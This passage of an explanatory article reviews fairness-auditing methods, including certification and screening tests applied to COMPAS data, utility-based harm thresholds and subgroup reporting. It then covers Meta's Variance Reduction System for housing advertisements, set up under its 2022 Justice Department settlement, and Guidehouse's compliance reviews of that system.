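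An auditor who can impose a fine should act only in the second case, but one deciding where to investigate next should probably look at both. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) design separate tests for these two aims, which they call "violation certification" and "sensitivity screening".

The certification test limits the chance of a false alarm, for example to 5%, even when the true gap equals the tolerance. If the gap is smaller, the chance falls towards zero as the sample grows. The screening tests allow more false alarms so that they miss fewer violations. With Tang and colleagues' settings, the most sensitive screening test raises a false alarm about 12.6% of the time in large samples when the gap equals the tolerance.

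They compared the tests on simulated data with 26 groups of about 38 people each and a tolerance of 0.25. (The outcomes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.)

| | Certification | Most sensitive screening test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wrongly flagging at least one group when no group has a gap | 0% | 30% |
| The same when every group is exactly at the tolerance | 5% | 90% |
| Share of groups detected when every gap is twice the tolerance | 29% | 59% |

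Certification missed 71% of the groups whose gaps were twice what the tolerance allowed. A company with few applicants from a minority could break its own limit for years before anyone could prove it. Screening found twice as many violations, but its warnings would be of little use without a second, more careful check.

The screening tests also have a flawed component, which compares half of a group's members with the other half of the same group and so gives no information about the gap between groups. In large samples, this comparison raises an alarm 5% of the time even if the system is perfectly fair. According to the paper's large-sample formulas, an auditor would do better to run the certification test with a weaker standard of proof. If both tests raise false alarms 12.6% of the time when the gap equals the tolerance, the certification test detects 44% of violations that are one standard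 error beyond the tolerance, compared with 38% for the screening test.

Tang and colleagues applied the certification test to defendants with a COMPAS risk score of at least 5 out of 10. The share who reoffended was higher among Black defendants than white defendants, by at least 2.5 percentage points at 90% confidence. This is a certified violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three. The calculation treats the white defendants' share as exact, although it also comes from a sample, so the 2.5-point lower bound is probably too high.

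On this measure, white defendants are worse off, since a high score was more often wrong for them. ProPublica's measure showed the opposite. An auditor can establish whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, but someone else has to choose the measure, the direction of the gap and the size of the tolerance. Tang and colleagues have tried their tests only on simulations and this one public dataset.

### Reporting harm by outcome and by subgroup

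A user could also set a tolerance for the harm itself. Fadina and Schmidt propose a threshold for the difference in average utility between groups. If the college in their example accepted a difference of up to 5,000, it would exceed that limit with the loose tolerance alone, which produced a gap of 7,350. It would also exceed the limit with equal selection rates but unequal graduation rates, which produced a gap of 36,800 that a limit on selection rates alone would not catch.

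Reporting harm in this way can also point to remedies outside the software. In a mortgage example, Fadina and Schmidt find that a lender would have to soften the consequences of default as well as change its approval rates. An applicant can also judge a figure of 7,350 more easily than a tolerance of 0.05.

But the threshold for utility is no easier to justify than the tolerance it replaces, and it gives the user several new numbers to manipulate. If the college leaves student debt out of its calculation, the reported gap falls from 36,800 to 27,200, though nothing changes for the students. Fadina and Schmidt acknowledge that using individual utilities would require more data and a way to ask people about them. Colleges and lenders also rarely learn how the people they refused would have done. The proposal remains a mathematical framework with worked examples.

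Reporting results by subgroup addresses a different problem, since equal averages for men and women can hide poor results for, say, young Black women. In Tang and colleagues' COMPAS analysis, one large gap instead affected white women under 25. Among those who scored at least 5, the share who reoffended was at least 15.4 points below the average for everyone with such a score. But they tested each subgroup separately, so a few large gaps could appear by chance, and another subgroup with a large gap contained only 27 people.

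Tomar shows that such reports can also exaggerate. When one method narrowed a gap by race or sex, some result for the combined subgroups got worse in 94.2% of cases, but few of these models were accurate enough for an auditor to recommend. Among those that were, the figure was 61.7%, too close to the 55.0% from ordinary reruns to tell them apart. The method did change which subgroup was worst off more often than reruns did, in 73.4% of the flagged cases against 58.4%. An auditor who publishes only the worst result, without naming the subgroup, would miss that change. Tomar leaves out subgroups with fewer than 25 people because their results are too unstable, so this kind of report doesn't protect the smallest groups.

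### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over how its algorithms chose who saw housing advertisements. Meta settled within a week. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System". When an advertisement is reaching too few women, for example, the system changes the bids Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf so that more women see it.

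The settlement compares the people who saw an advertisement with those who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula, which adds up over the groups:

variance = ½ × sum of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the actual audience|

Both shares are measured in impressions, the number of times people see advertisements. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men get 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Removing it would require moving about a tenth of the impressions from women to men.

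Meta and the department then negotiated what share of advertisements had to stay within a variance of 10% and within the stricter limit of 5%. The targets rose in stages, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* explains. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked the results in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and a later report with the same title, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). These are the figures for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

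| Limit on variance | Early 2023: target | Early 2023: result | Late 2023: target | Late 2023: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Meta met every target, and results improved as the targets rose. Of the proposed safeguards, this one has the best evidence that an outside limit can change a large system. Meta beat the final targets by only 1.3 to 3.1 points, though it is unclear from the reports whether it could have done better. The targets also allow large gaps, since up to 19% of these advertisements could exceed a variance of 10% by race, with no limit on how far.

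Meta's figures were hard to check because it doesn't ask users their race. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and Guidehouse found that the results depended on how confident an estimate had to be. Meta also protects these estimates with differential privacy, which adds random noise. This noise can affect whether a company appears to meet a fairness limit. When Guidehouse tested the calculations on artificial data, 54.2% of advertisements met the 5% limit without the noise, but only 32.9% met it with the noise. Meta's own analysis suggested that the noise would usually make its results look worse.

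Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays, works from totals that Meta supplies. Guidehouse can confirm Meta's arithmetic and test its methods on artificial data, but it doesn't run test advertisements, so it can do little to check whether the totals are right.

Imana and colleagues also criticize what the targets measure. Suppose men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, and an advertisement gets 500 impressions from each. The variance is zero even if the men's impressions came from 500 people and the women's came from 50 people who saw it ten times each. If another advertisement gets 400 impressions from men and 600 from women, Meta could also reach zero by showing it to women 200 fewer times, which would help nobody. Every advertisement above the minimum size counts equally, whether it gets a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta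 could meet the targets by concentrating on small advertisers. Imana and colleagues show that the terms allow this, not that Meta did it, and the Justice Department says that the system operates on all housing advertisements.

Researchers bought pairs of identical advertisements and ran one of each pair with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced variance, but the advertisements reached fewer different people for the same money. Advertisers therefore paid for the improvement, and some people who might have seen an advertisement for a flat or house did not. The loss was avoidable, since an alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. Guidehouse could not have found this loss in its reviews because Meta doesn't have to report costs to it.

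The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports up to the end of 2024. The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. By then, Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement's targets never covered.
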